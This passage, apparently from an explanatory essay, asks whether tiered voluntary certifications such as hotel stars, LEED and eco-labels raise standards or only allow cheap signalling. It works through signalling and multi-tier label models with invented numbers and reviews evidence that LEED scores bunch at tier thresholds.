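# Do tiered voluntary safety certifications raise standards or let firms signal cheaply?

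## What is a tiered voluntary certification, and how would we know it raises standards?

In a voluntary certification scheme, firms can choose to apply for a mark for meeting a published list of requirements. Some schemes have a single mark, while tiered schemes have several ranked marks. LEED, an American scheme for green buildings, runs from Certified through Silver and Gold to Platinum, and some labels for internet-connected devices run from Level 1 to Level 4. Developers of the most capable AI systems use a similar graded form in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable.

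Grades can give a firm far from the top a goal within reach, and give a firm that has earned the lowest grade a reason to keep improving. But if the lowest grade takes almost no effort, a careless firm can display much the same mark as a careful one. To tell which of these happens, we need to define our terms and decide what would count as evidence.

### The terms, with hotel stars as the example

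*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, uses the wording of the standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 to distinguish certification by a third party from a firm's own declaration, and adds that neither is by itself a legal guarantee. In everyday usage, though, plenty of firms call a mark a certificate when nobody outside the firm has checked anything.

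Hotel stars are an example of tiered certification. Hotels in 21 European countries can apply for one to five stars under a common catalogue, Hotelstars Union's *Criteria 2025* (2024), which lists 239 criteria. Most earn points, such as 10 for an electric car charging station and 30 for rooms of at least 30 square metres. Each star level is a *tier*, one of several ranked grades with its own requirements. A *threshold* is the score or requirement that separates one tier from the next. The point thresholds here are 95, 180, 270, 410 and 610, out of a possible 988. Each tier also has mandatory criteria, 49 at one star and 113 at five. Five stars require a reception staffed around the clock, so a hotel with 650 points but no such reception can get at most four stars, with the suffix "Superior".

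The *floor* is the lowest standard a firm must meet to join. For hotels, it is 95 points and the 49 criteria for one star. *How hotel star ratings are awarded* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that a hotel that fails on hygiene or safety gets no stars. The law can also set a floor, below which nobody may sell.

Thresholds turn a long scale into a few steps. Hotels with 272 and 408 points both get three stars if they meet the mandatory criteria, but three more points could earn the second hotel a fourth star. Suppose a three-star hotel has 402 points and already meets every mandatory criterion for four stars. It can reach four stars by installing a car charger. If it would not otherwise have bought the charger, this is *upgrading*, which means doing more than one otherwise would in order to reach a higher tier. The upgrade may not make guests much better off.

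Schemes also differ in who checks that the firm meets the requirements. Under *self-declaration*, the firm states that it meets them and receives the mark without an outside check. Under *third-party assessment*, an independent body checks first, although the firm may be paying it. Hotel stars combine the two. Under the Austrian Professional Hotel Association's *Hotel Classification Procedure 2025-2030* (2025), the hotelier fills in a questionnaire and confirms the mandatory criteria, and then a commission of at least two people (three for five-star hotels) inspects the building. Inspectors return every three to six years, may come unannounced, and can lower or withdraw the stars. Between visits, the scheme relies on the hotelier's own monitoring. The procedure describes the commissions as independent, but in most of Austria the hotel trade's own section of the Economic Chamber appoints them.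 The label "third-party" therefore doesn't show how independent an assessor is.

### Why buyers need marks, and when a mark is worth reading

Buyers often can't judge quality before they buy, and sometimes they can't afterward either. A hotel guest can see the lobby in photographs but not how often the hotel washes its mattress covers. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a driver whose brakes wear out early and who may never learn whether the car was at fault. Brands and past experience help, but not much with things people buy once or twice in a lifetime. Warranties tend to cover outright failure rather than degrees of quality. A certifier has expertise that buyers lack, can pool many buyers' experiences, and rates sellers on one scale. A legal minimum doesn't provide such a scale because, as Dranove and Jin point out, buyers can't use it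 to distinguish between products that exceed it.

When buyers can't judge quality, good sellers may leave the market. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote to explain that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets out George Akerlof's argument about used cars. In an example with invented numbers, half the cars on sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay 10,000 for a good car and 4,000 for a bad one, but they can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average, 7,000. An owner who values a good car at 8,000 keeps it, and only bad cars remain on the market. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Applied to certificates, the term means the tendency of worse firms to seek a mark more often than better ones. Worse firms may have the most to gain from looking respectable, because buyers would otherwise avoid them.

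A mark can prevent this only if it costs a careless firm sufficiently more than a careful one, a condition Michael Spence worked out for job applicants who use education to show their ability. The difference has to come from the requirements and the checking, because both firms pay the same application fee. A careful firm has already done most of what the requirements call for, whereas a careless one must start from scratch or get a false statement past an inspector. Where the requirements are slight or nobody checks, the mark is a *cheap signal*: it costs a careless firm about as little as a careful one, so buyers can learn little from it.

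Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, puts the buyer's side of this into one line of probability. Seeing a mark should raise a sensible buyer's confidence only if

P(mark | trustworthy) > P(mark | untrustworthy),

that is, only if trustworthy firms obtain the mark at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. Take 1,000 websites, of which 800 are trustworthy, so that a buyer who knows nothing else should be 80% confident in any of them.

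- If half of the trustworthy sites and a tenth of the others get the mark, 400 of the 420 marked sites are trustworthy, and confidence rises to 95%.
- If half of each group gets it, the figure is 400 out of 500, which is the 80% the buyer started with.
- If a fifth of the trustworthy sites and three fifths of the others get it, only 160 of 280 are trustworthy. At 57%, the mark has become a reason to stay away.

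Edelman argues that firms can keep paying for a worthless mark because some buyers are slow to see through it and others never do. While the slow buyers are learning, firms that join later benefit from the good reputation of the first members. A scheme's survival or long membership list is therefore weak evidence that its marks mean anything.

A certification can be informative without raising standards. If the only applicants are firms that already met the requirements, buyers learn which firms are careful, but no firm changes what it does. That may still be useful, since buyers can switch to the better firms, but it is not what people usually mean by raising standards.

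### Three tests

The easiest evidence to collect is the distribution of scores around the thresholds. If firms value a higher tier, some will adjust their scores to reach it. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling* (Hyland, Alberini and Lyons, 2016) defines *bunching* as an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold together with a shortage on the unfavourable side. Measuring it requires estimating how the scores would be distributed without the threshold. For LEED, *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) drops the buildings next to each threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and compares the curve with the actual number of buildings at each score. It assumes that one more point brings the same practical benefit on either side of a threshold, so a jump there reflects the value of the grade itself. Much of the method's appeal is that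 it needs no data on uncertified buildings.

A more demanding test compares certified firms with similar uncertified ones. Blackman and Rivera (2011), in *Producer-Level Benefits of Sustainability Certification*, explain why simpler comparisons mislead. Producers who already meet a standard have the strongest reason to join, since they benefit without new investment. If the coffee farmers who seek an organic certificate have long protected their soil, certified farms will show less erosion than uncertified farms even if certification changed nothing. Comparing the same farms before and after certification can also mislead, because incomes may rise when the world price of coffee does.

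Researchers need to estimate how certified firms would have fared without the certificate. Ideally, a scheme would choose randomly among qualified applicants, which requires planning the study along with the scheme. Otherwise, researchers can match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, education and history. Matching works only on traits they can observe, and a skilled manager may both seek certificates and run a cleaner operation. Researchers can also compare how much each group changed over time. If certified firms cut their energy use from 100 units to 85 while similar uncertified firms went from 100 to 90, the scheme's estimated effect is a cut of 5 units, not 15, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, separately examines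 whether the standard attracted companies that already performed better and whether adopting it led to further improvement.

In a tiered scheme, we also have to compare the tiers separately. Firms in the lowest tier may differ from uncertified firms while the higher tiers add nothing, or the lowest tier may require nothing substantial while the higher ones are demanding. An average over all certified firms would hide both patterns.

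The last question is whether real outcomes improve, such as less energy used, fewer breaches or less harm. A score can rise without any change in the outcome. The Irish home energy certificate, for example, gives its result in kilowatt-hours per square metre per year, but Hyland and colleagues explain that an assessor calculates this figure from assumed typical behaviour, not from a meter, and that it leaves out televisions, fridges and other appliances. A family that responds to better insulation by keeping the house warmer will use more energy than the calculated figure. Breaches are harder to count than kilowatt-hours, because a firm that looks for them carefully will find more. Blackman and Rivera note that some logging practices show their full effect on a forest only after many years, so a short study can miss a real benefit.

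Outcome data still need a fair comparison, because energy use, for example, may fall everywhere when prices rise. The most convincing evidence measures a real outcome for certified firms and similar uncertified ones over the same period.

### Two readings of bunching

Much of the evidence on tiers consists of bunching, where many firms score just above a threshold, because scores are much easier to obtain than outcomes. Bunching doesn't prove that the threshold raised those firms' scores, as an example with nine invented firms shows. The threshold for the higher tier is 60. The second column gives the scores that an observer sees, and the other two give scores that the same firms might have had without the threshold.

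| Firm | Observed score | Without the threshold, if it pulled firms up | Without the threshold, if it made firms stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| B | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| C | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 62 |
| E | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| F | 60 | 58 | 64 |
| G | 60 | 59 | 65 |
| H | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| I | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Four firms scored exactly at the threshold, with nobody between 55 and 59 or between 61 and 67. The threshold added 10 points of effort in total if those four would otherwise have scored in the high fifties, but removed 14 if they would have scored in the low sixties. The observed scores would be the same in either case, or in a mixture of the two. For example, if D and E had come up from 56 and 57 while F and G had come down from 64 and 65, the net effect would be a loss of only 2 points.

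Both readings follow from the same incentive. In the model that Matisoff and colleagues use, a firm invests more to reach a threshold that brings a better price, then stops unless further spending pays for itself through lower costs. They emphasise the improvement this encourages in buildings just below a threshold. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, consider builders who would have aimed higher if the threshold had been higher. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, likewise warns that a simple pass mark may crowd out high quality. How plausible it is that certification holds firms back depends on what the scheme is compared with. A firm at 60 lacks a reason to reach 65 that it would have under a scheme that published every raw score or set a higher threshold, but it might also lack that reason if there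 were no scheme at all.

Firms D to G may instead have true scores of 56 to 59 that a friendly assessor recorded as 60. Hyland and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility for home energy certificates, where an assessor who wants repeat business has a motive to score generously near a threshold. The cluster of scores at 60 would then not reflect a change in any building.

With thousands of firms instead of nine, a researcher can check whether scores are missing below or above the threshold. A shortage just below it suggests that firms upgraded or were marked generously, while a shortage further above suggests that firms stopped improving once they reached it. But this inference depends on the smooth curve, which is itself an estimate. Records of the same firms from before the threshold existed are better evidence, as are scores of similar firms outside the scheme.

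### How the schemes differ

Most of the schemes researchers have studied do not combine tiers, voluntary participation and independent checks. Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances and buildings, has only one level, though American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* describes it as voluntary and independently checked. When Edelman wrote about TRUSTe and BBBOnline, they issued seals to websites that promised to handle personal data properly.

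| Scheme | Voluntary or mandatory | Tiers | Who checks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelstars (Austria) | Voluntary | Five | Hotelier declares, then a trade-appointed commission inspects | Austrian Professional Hotel Association |
| LEED (buildings) | Voluntary | Four | Outside reviewers, credit by credit | Matisoff and colleagues |
| Energy Star (appliances, buildings) | Voluntary | One | Independent third party | American Action Forum |
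| Irish Building Energy Rating (homes) | Mandatory for sale or letting | Fifteen, A1 to G | Licensed independent assessors | Hyland and colleagues |
| TRUSTe (websites) | Voluntary | One seal | Mainly the site's own statements and user complaints | Edelman |
| BBBOnline (websites) | Voluntary | One seal | The certifier, with somewhat stricter requirements than TRUSTe | Edelman |

These differences limit what we can learn from each scheme. Irish owners need a certificate to sell or let, so their scores can show how people behave near a threshold but not which owners would have volunteered. Energy Star and the website seals have no higher tier, and evidence about them bears on who joins and where firms stop. LEED fits the question better because builders choose both whether to apply and which tier to aim for.

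## When does theory predict that tiers lift firms?

Firms will work towards a higher tier only if it earns them something, which it will do only if buyers have reason to trust it. Michael Spence's condition on the cost of a signal describes when buyers have that reason.

### What a mark has to cost

Suppose that a mark is worth 100 a year to a firm, in invented units, because buyers take firms that hold it to be careful. If meeting the requirements costs a careful firm 40 and a careless firm 150, only careful firms apply, and the buyers are right. The condition is

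cost to a careful firm < value of the mark < cost to a careless firm.

A certification can fail to distinguish careful firms from careless ones even if it costs careless firms more. When it costs careful firms 40 and careless firms 90, both apply, so buyers learn nothing from the mark and stop paying extra for it. Making the requirements 50% more demanding raises the costs to 60 and 135, and only careful firms apply. Tripling the original requirements raises the costs to 120 and 270, and no firms apply.

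A single threshold can only split firms into two groups. If there are three kinds of firm, buyers can learn more from two tiers. In the next example, also invented, Silver is worth 40 to a firm and Gold 100.

| Firm | Cost of Silver | Cost of Gold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 50 | Gold, for a gain of 50 |
| Middling | 30 | 120 | Silver, for a gain of 10 |
| Careless | 60 | 240 | No mark |

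Gold brings in 60 more than Silver, which covers the careful firm's extra cost of 40 but not the middling firm's extra 90. Now suppose the scheme awards Silver on self-declaration, which costs a careless firm only 5. Careless firms join, and buyers pay less for Silver. Once its value drops below 30, middling firms leave, so only careless firms hold Silver, while Gold still identifies careful ones. A scheme's lowest tier can therefore be a cheap signal even when its top tier is informative.

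Comparing costs in this way ignores the label's effect on what buyers expect of the products on sale, and therefore on whether firms make a profit at all. *Green Lemons* includes this effect in a model of a public eco-label and finds that, under some conditions, the label reduces the supply of green products.

Spence's condition is also limited to whether a mark informs buyers. A model can predict whether tiers lift firms only if the firms in it choose how much safety work to do.

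### How an easy tier lowers the top one

*A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) models a market with many small firms, some low-cost and some high-cost. Meeting a standard of stringency s costs a firm c × s², so doubling the stringency quadruples the cost. The parameter c is smaller for low-cost firms. Each firm sells one unit, and buyers can't judge a product's greenness without a label. Buyers' taste for greenness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each buyer values a product at their taste multiplied by the product's stringency. The model expresses the number of firms as a share of the number of buyers.

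Consider an example with 0.2 low-cost firms (c = 0.2) and 0.4 high-cost firms (c = 0.8). A campaign group sets the standards to maximize the total gain, which is the sum of the stringency levels that all firms meet.

If the group offers one ambitious label, low-cost firms sell to the keenest fifth of buyers. The least keen of these has taste 0.8, so the price is 0.8 times the standard. At a standard of 4, the price and the cost are both 3.2, so 4 is the highest standard the group can set. A high-cost firm would have to spend 12.8 to meet it, so it stays out and does nothing. The total gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

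The group could add a basic tier for the high-cost firms. With 0.6 firms labelled, the least keen buyer has taste 0.4, and the highest basic standard that high-cost firms can afford is 0.5, where price and cost are both 0.2. But low-cost firms can meet that standard for only 0.05, so each would earn 0.15 by dropping to the basic tier.

The basic tier also pulls down the price at the top, because keen buyers now have a cheaper alternative. A buyer with taste 0.8 will pay the basic price plus 0.8 for each unit of extra stringency. If the top tier stays at 4, that comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.0, which is less than the cost of 3.2. At 3.5, the price is 2.6 and the cost 2.45, so a low-cost firm earns 0.15 and no longer gains by dropping down. In general,

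highest top standard = (1 − share of low-cost firms) ÷ their cost parameter − basic standard.

Economists call this an incentive compatibility constraint. Making the basic tier one unit stricter makes the top tier one unit less strict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the number of firms of each kind, as swapping the two group sizes shows.

| Firms | Labels | Top standard | Basic standard | Total gain |
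|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 low-cost, 0.4 high-cost | One ambitious label | 4 | None | 0.8 |
| 0.2 low-cost, 0.4 high-cost | Two tiers | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| 0.4 low-cost, 0.2 high-cost | One ambitious label | 3 | None | 1.2 |
| 0.4 low-cost, 0.2 high-cost | Two tiers | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The basic tier adds 0.5 to the total for every high-cost firm and subtracts 0.5 for every low-cost firm, so it raises the total only if high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones.

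A group that added the basic tier but kept the top at 4 would do worse still. By the same formulas, half of the low-cost firms would drop to the basic tier, making the top tier scarce enough for the other half to stay. With 0.1 firms at 4 and 0.5 firms at 0.5, the total would be 0.65, compared with 0.8 under the single label.

The trade-off exists only when a scheme already requires nearly as much as low-cost firms will accept. If the single label's standard were 3, the group could add the basic tier without changing the top tier, and the total would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. So before blaming an easy tier for a weak top tier, one would want to know whether the top tier was ever near that limit.

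Two tiers also work better than one only if the gap in costs is wide enough. Suppose there are 0.1 low-cost firms with c = 0.6 and 0.2 high-cost firms with c = 0.8. High-cost firms can meet a basic standard of 0.875, but the top tier could be set no higher than 0.625, which is below the basic standard. A single basic label for all firms therefore does best. Fischer and Lyon expect a campaign group to use tiers where high-cost firms are numerous and the cost gap is wide.

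The model assumes that every labelled product meets its standard, so it can represent a tier that is too easy but not a careless firm that gets a mark by making a false statement.

### Who sets the standards

An industry association would instead set the tiers to maximize total profit. In the first example, with 0.2 low-cost firms, it would set the top tier at 2, where low-cost firms earn the most. It would set the basic tier at 0.125, below the 0.25 at which high-cost firms earn the most, because a better basic product lowers the price firms can charge for the top tier. The total gain would be 0.45, half of what the campaign group achieves with two tiers.

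When the association and the campaign group compete and both can offer tiers, Fischer and Lyon find a single stable outcome, in which each tier settles at the level most profitable for its firms. In the example, that is 2 for the top tier and 0.25 for the basic tier. The campaign group can't attract low-cost firms to a stricter top tier, because the association's label is more profitable for them. But it can stop the association from holding the basic tier down to 0.125, because high-cost firms prefer 0.25. The total gain is 0.5, slightly more than under the association alone and much less than the 0.9 under the campaign group alone.

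If each sponsor can offer only one label, the outcome depends on how much firms' costs differ. When the gap is narrow, the group sets the ambitious label and the association sets the basic one. When it is wide, the roles can reverse, because the association may prefer an exclusive label with a high price to one that every firm can meet. The roles reverse in the example, where the association sets the ambitious label at 2, the group asks high-cost firms for 0.5, and the total is 0.6.

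| Who sets the standards | Top standard | Basic standard | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group, one label | 4 | None | 0.8 |
| Campaign group, two tiers | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Industry association, two tiers | 2 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| Both, one label each | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both, with two tiers each | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Competition between single labels can give more protection than a campaign group with only one label, but only if the cost gap between firms is wide and high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones. The example shows that even these conditions may not be enough. Competition between tiered labels always gives less protection than the campaign group would alone. The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019), adds that the tiered outcome holds when new producers can enter the market.

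Fischer and Lyon's main example of such competition is forestry. Campaign groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and the American timber industry's association responded a year later with the more flexible Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The two sets of standards have moved closer together, which fits the model. But Fischer and Lyon also cite research finding that both have become stricter over time, perhaps because buyers' preferences changed, and the model doesn't account for that. They also acknowledge that many competing eco-labels have just one level, although their model predicts tiers. This may be because buyers find many grades confusing or because firms' costs don't differ enough.

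The predictions depend largely on what a model assumes about firms' costs. Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, find that industry sponsors don't care whether a scheme has grades or competitors. Environmental groups want grades only if buyers' preferences are skewed in a particular way, and governments decide by weighing private against public benefits. Fischer and Lyon trace the disagreement to Li and van 't Veld's assumption that every firm pays the same to go green, which leaves no low-cost firms for an industry association to favour. Costs surely differ in most trades that use graded marks, so Fischer and Lyon's assumption seems the better one here.

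A certifier may also want to maximise its own profit. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, a monopoly certifier that does so reveals only whether a product exceeds a minimal standard. Buyers assume the worst of any firm without a certificate, so firms will pay a lot for one, and an easy standard lets nearly all of them buy one. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure instead. Fischer and Lyon reach nearly the opposite conclusion about competition, but they model how much firms do, whereas Lizzeri models how much buyers learn. Fischer and Lyon also doubt that eco-label certifiers maximise profit, since many are non-profits that are often close to bankruptcy.

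*Coarse Grades* notes that the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product passed, while the mandatory American EnergyGuide label on large appliances shows exact energy use. This difference would fit a certifier that benefits from vagueness, but a simple pass is also easier to read, so the difference doesn't establish the certifier's motive.

### What buyers make of a lower tier

All this assumes that buyers know what each tier requires, and often they don't. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) mentions that 89% of televisions qualified for Energy Star at the time, but only 11% of light fixtures did. A buyer who sees the label on an unfamiliar kind of product has to guess whether the product is good or the standard is easy to meet.

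Buyers' guess about how strict the standard is depends on who displays the label. If a notoriously dirty firm has it, they suspect that the standard is low. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member. It hurts the firms that a label could help most, those that have a bad reputation but have become good.

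In the model's simplest case, a product's quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Before seeing a label, a buyer expects a quality of 0.5. If the buyer knows the standard, a label raises this expectation to 0.75 on average. If the buyer doesn't, the label raises it only to 0.67 and lowers the buyer's estimate of the standard from 0.5 to 0.33.

When buyers can't tell hard labels from easy ones, adding more labels makes each one less informative, because buyers can infer only that a labeled firm met the easiest standard. In the same example, a label raises expected quality to 0.625 if there are two labels and to 0.54 if there are ten. As the number of labels grows, what buyers learn from one shrinks toward nothing, but firms with good reputations may still pay for one because buyers would take its absence as a bad sign.

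Tiers under one certifier avoid part of this problem, as Harbaugh and colleagues point out, because buyers know that Gold beats Silver even if they know nothing else about either. But buyers can't infer from the order of the tiers how hard the lowest one is to reach, so a well-known bad firm in that tier would still make them suspicious of it.

A lower tier can carry a stigma even when buyers fully understand it. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) consider sellers who can apply first to a demanding certifier and then, if it rejects them, to an easier one. The demanding certifier keeps rejections secret. Suppose a product is worth 100 if it is high-quality and 40 if it is low-quality, 30% of products are high-quality, and sellers don't know which kind they have. Applying twice causes a delay that reduces the product's value by a tenth.

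If all sellers go straight to the easier certifier, its certificate is worth the average, 58. But then a single seller does better by trying the demanding one first, with an expected return of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 58, or about 66.5. If every seller does this, the easier certificate shows that the demanding certifier rejected the product, so it is worth only 40, and the expected return falls to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 = 55.2. Sellers would be better off if they all went straight to the easier certifier, but a seller who did so alone would get only 40.

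Publishing rejections would bring sellers' average back to 58 in this example, because buyers would recognise a reject and sellers would no longer gain by trying the demanding certifier first. A certifier that awards both grades after one assessment would also give sellers an average of 58, with no delay. Sellers would pay up to 2.8 for that, the difference between 58 and 55.2. Farhi and colleagues therefore expect more multi-tier certifiers where fine grading is cheap and sellers are in a hurry, and fewer where sellers dislike having their exact quality revealed.

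The stigma may raise quality. In an extension of the model, sellers choose how much effort to put into their product before applying. If everyone applies for the easier certificate, good and acceptable products get the same mark, so extra effort earns nothing and sellers make as little as they can. If everyone tries for the top certificate first, effort improves their chance of getting it, so quality is higher. A rule that makes rejections public can lower quality.

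This points the opposite way from Fischer and Lyon's example, in which the basic tier keeps the top tier's standard low. The difference is how attractive the lower tier is. Low-cost firms in that example could earn 0.15 in the basic tier, so the top tier had to be worth at least that much to them. A stigma would reduce what they could earn in the basic tier, so the top tier's standard could be higher. Scheme designers who want firms to move up have a reason not to make the lowest tier too respectable, although a tier that is worth nothing won't attract high-cost firms.

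### Where the assumptions conflict

| Model | Can firms improve? | What do buyers know about the standard? | What does the certifier want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Lyon | Yes, at costs that differ between firms | Exactly what each tier requires | Environmental gain or industry profit |
| Lizzeri | No | What the certifier has chosen to reveal | Its own profit |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | No | Only how hard it is likely to be | Not modelled |
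| Farhi and colleagues | Only in an extension | What each certificate requires, but not always who failed to get it | Fees or market share |

The second column matters most for whether tiers lift firms. Harbaugh et al. and Lizzeri hold quality fixed, so firms in their models can't upgrade. The models can only show whether a mark would be worth upgrading for.

Lizzeri's result changes when sellers can choose their quality because, as *Opacity and honest certification* explains, a certifier that reveals almost nothing gives them no incentive to invest in it. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could see it for themselves.

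Finer grades are not necessarily better. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) models producers who may try to bribe the certifier. In this model, a deliberately imprecise rule can make honest certification more attractive to good producers, who may then invest more than they would under full disclosure.

Fischer and Lyon's weakest assumption is probably that buyers know exactly what each tier demands. In their model, the price of the top tier depends on buyers paying for every extra unit of stringency. Buyers who know only that one tier is higher than another may pay more for the higher tier regardless of how much stricter it is. A certifier would then gain little from making the tiers differ much in stringency.

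### An extra tier can mislead buyers near a new threshold

*Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* (Ansink and Klapwijk, 2026) models buyers who see a product's price, quality and tier, but not its exact greenness, which they infer from the tier and from cues such as price.

Imagine two products of the same quality with greenness scores of 0.18 and 0.22. A buyer would pay 5 for a full point of greenness, so the greener product is worth 0.20 more to this buyer, but it costs 0.50 more. With two tiers, both products fall in the same one, and the buyer sensibly takes the cheaper. Now a regulator adds a threshold at 0.20. If products in the lower tier average 0.10 and those in the upper tier 0.35, the buyer sees a gap of 0.25, worth 1.25, and switches. The buyer has paid 0.50 for something worth 0.20. (The two scores and the new threshold are Ansink and Klapwijk's, and the other numbers are invented.)

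The label became more informative on average, but this buyer made a worse choice. Buyers as a whole lose if those who switch lose on average. Such mistakes are more common when the tier makes a small difference look big, and when buyers treat a high price as a sign of greenness.

The model holds products fixed, but Ansink and Klapwijk discuss what would happen if firms responded. If firms improved only enough to pass a threshold, the market would fill with products that differ in tier but barely in greenness, and buyers would be more likely to make mistakes. The switch would be worthwhile if firms improved substantially. Bunching just above thresholds can therefore harm buyers even when every firm has made real improvements, if those improvements are small.

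They tested parts of this in an online experiment with American respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk in July 2020. Respondents chose between rolls of trash bags that differed in price, thickness and an invented "enviro-score". The score was red or green for 311 people, and red, yellow or green for 308. Each person made eight choices among three rolls, with the option to buy none, at prices set around what their household normally paid.

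| Result | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of green rather than red on the chance of choosing a product | +6 points | +21 points |
| Effect of yellow rather than red | No yellow tier | +17 points |
| Effect of a 10% higher price | About 0 | −1 point |
| Share who judged greenness by price when only price differed | 42.8% | 27.8% |

The extra tier made the top label more attractive, which makes mistakes more likely in the model. It also made people less inclined to judge greenness by price, which makes mistakes less likely. The model assumes this habit doesn't change, so the experiment differs from it on this point. Ansink and Klapwijk don't estimate whether buyers ended up better or worse off.

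The numbers warrant caution, partly because the purchases were hypothetical. The analysis treats the groups as randomly assigned, but the two surveys were never open at the same time, so the groups may have differed in who happened to be online. The two-tier group had more college graduates (75% against 64%). When a choice was repeated, a quarter of respondents in each group changed their answer.

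The experiment tested buyers, not firms, but its estimates suggest the incentives firms would face. On a scale where red is worth 0, yellow was worth 0.71 and green 0.82. If real buyers valued the tiers this way, moving from red to yellow would pay a firm more than six times as much as moving from yellow to green. Most firms would aim for yellow and stay there unless reaching green were very cheap.

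### Predictions that evidence can check

Several of these predictions concern things that researchers can observe in a real scheme.

- An easy tier should bring in firms that would otherwise have stayed out, and they should do more than similar firms outside the scheme.
- Adding an easy tier should pull some firms down from the top, or force the scheme to relax its top requirements, and the loss should be largest where many firms can improve cheaply. Taking tiers away should show the same trade-off in reverse, which is why a simulation of LEED with two tiers instead of four is useful evidence.
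- Where a careless firm can get the lowest tier for next to nothing, firms in that tier should be no better than firms without a mark, and possibly worse, as with the adverse selection that Edelman examined in privacy seals. Tiers that require costly outside checks should not show this.
- Firms should bunch at the thresholds that buyers pay for. If buyers care mostly about avoiding the worst grade, the middle thresholds should attract more firms than the top one.
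- Schemes that industry associations run should have lower basic tiers than schemes that campaign groups run, and a campaign group's top tier should weaken after an industry rival with tiers appears.
- If an outside certifier starts to publish rejections, more firms should apply straight for an easier certificate, and they should put less effort into quality beforehand.

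## Do green building tiers produce greener buildings?

Researchers can use LEED to check several of these predictions, because the US Green Building Council, the non-profit that runs it, publishes the scores and tiers of thousands of buildings. The Council launched LEED in 1998. By January 2025 it had certified more than 123,000 projects, according to slides by its staff member Karen Jernigan.

### How a building earns its tier

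LEED awards points for green features, and a building's total determines its tier. In LEED v4, released in 2013, a building can earn up to 110 points in nine categories. Zarghami and Ahmad (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the LEED green building rating system*, list 33 points for energy, 16 each for location and indoor environment, 13 for materials, 11 for water and 10 for the site. The other 11 are for innovation, regional priorities and integrated planning. Every building must meet some minimum requirements. Beyond those, the builder chooses which points to pursue, and a point for water counts as much as a point for energy.

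| Tier | Points needed in versions 2.0 to 2.2 (out of 69) | Points needed since 2009 (out of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 26 | 40 |
| Silver | 33 | 50 |
| Gold | 39 | 60 |
| Platinum | 52 | 80 |

Some LEED points cost far more than others. Rysman and colleagues cite bicycle racks and showers as cheap and the clean-up of a contaminated site as expensive. They put LEED's fees at about $3,000 and other costs, excluding construction and materials, at roughly $30,000 for a typical 50,000-square-foot building. Higher tiers also cost more to build. One estimate they cite puts the extra cost over a conventional building at 0.66% for Certified, 2.1% for Silver, 4.4% for Gold and 6.5% for Platinum. They also cite research that found rents about 3% higher and sale prices about 16% higher in green-rated buildings, and another study that found larger premiums for higher tiers.

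The project team submits documents for each credit, once after the design phase and again after construction. According to Matisoff and colleagues, reviewers reject many credits at first, and the team can then appeal, send more evidence or give up the credit. Teams therefore often aim for a few more points than their target tier requires.

### Where the scores cluster

Matisoff and colleagues counted how many of 5,238 new-construction projects under versions 2.0 to 2.2 received each score. Near the Gold threshold of 39 points, 150 buildings scored 37, 48 scored 38, 523 scored 39 and 437 scored 40. The pattern was similar at the other thresholds, with 66 buildings one point short of Silver and 494 exactly on it, and one building one point short of Platinum and 65 exactly on it. The statistical test used at the thresholds showed no jump at 43 points, where no tier begins.

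Rysman and colleagues found the same pattern in 849 commercial buildings under the 2009 rules, which set the thresholds at different scores. The clusters moved with the thresholds, so they are hard to explain by anything other than the tiers.

Commercial advantage can't be the only reason for the clusters. In the more cautious of Matisoff and colleagues' two estimates, the excess at the two lowest scores of each tier was 21.9% of projects for non-profit owners, 19.4% for governments and 18.3% for firms. The researchers suggest that non-profits may want to impress donors. Among building types, restaurants were unusually common just above all three upper thresholds. Health care buildings were unusually rare just above Silver and Platinum, possibly because hospitals face strict rules on what they can charge, so a better label brings them little extra income.

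### Is one building in five greener?

Matisoff and colleagues infer from these clusters that one building in five is greener than it would have been without the tiers. The inference depends on their smoothed comparison curve, which they drew in two versions, leaving out either one or two scores on each side of every threshold before smoothing.

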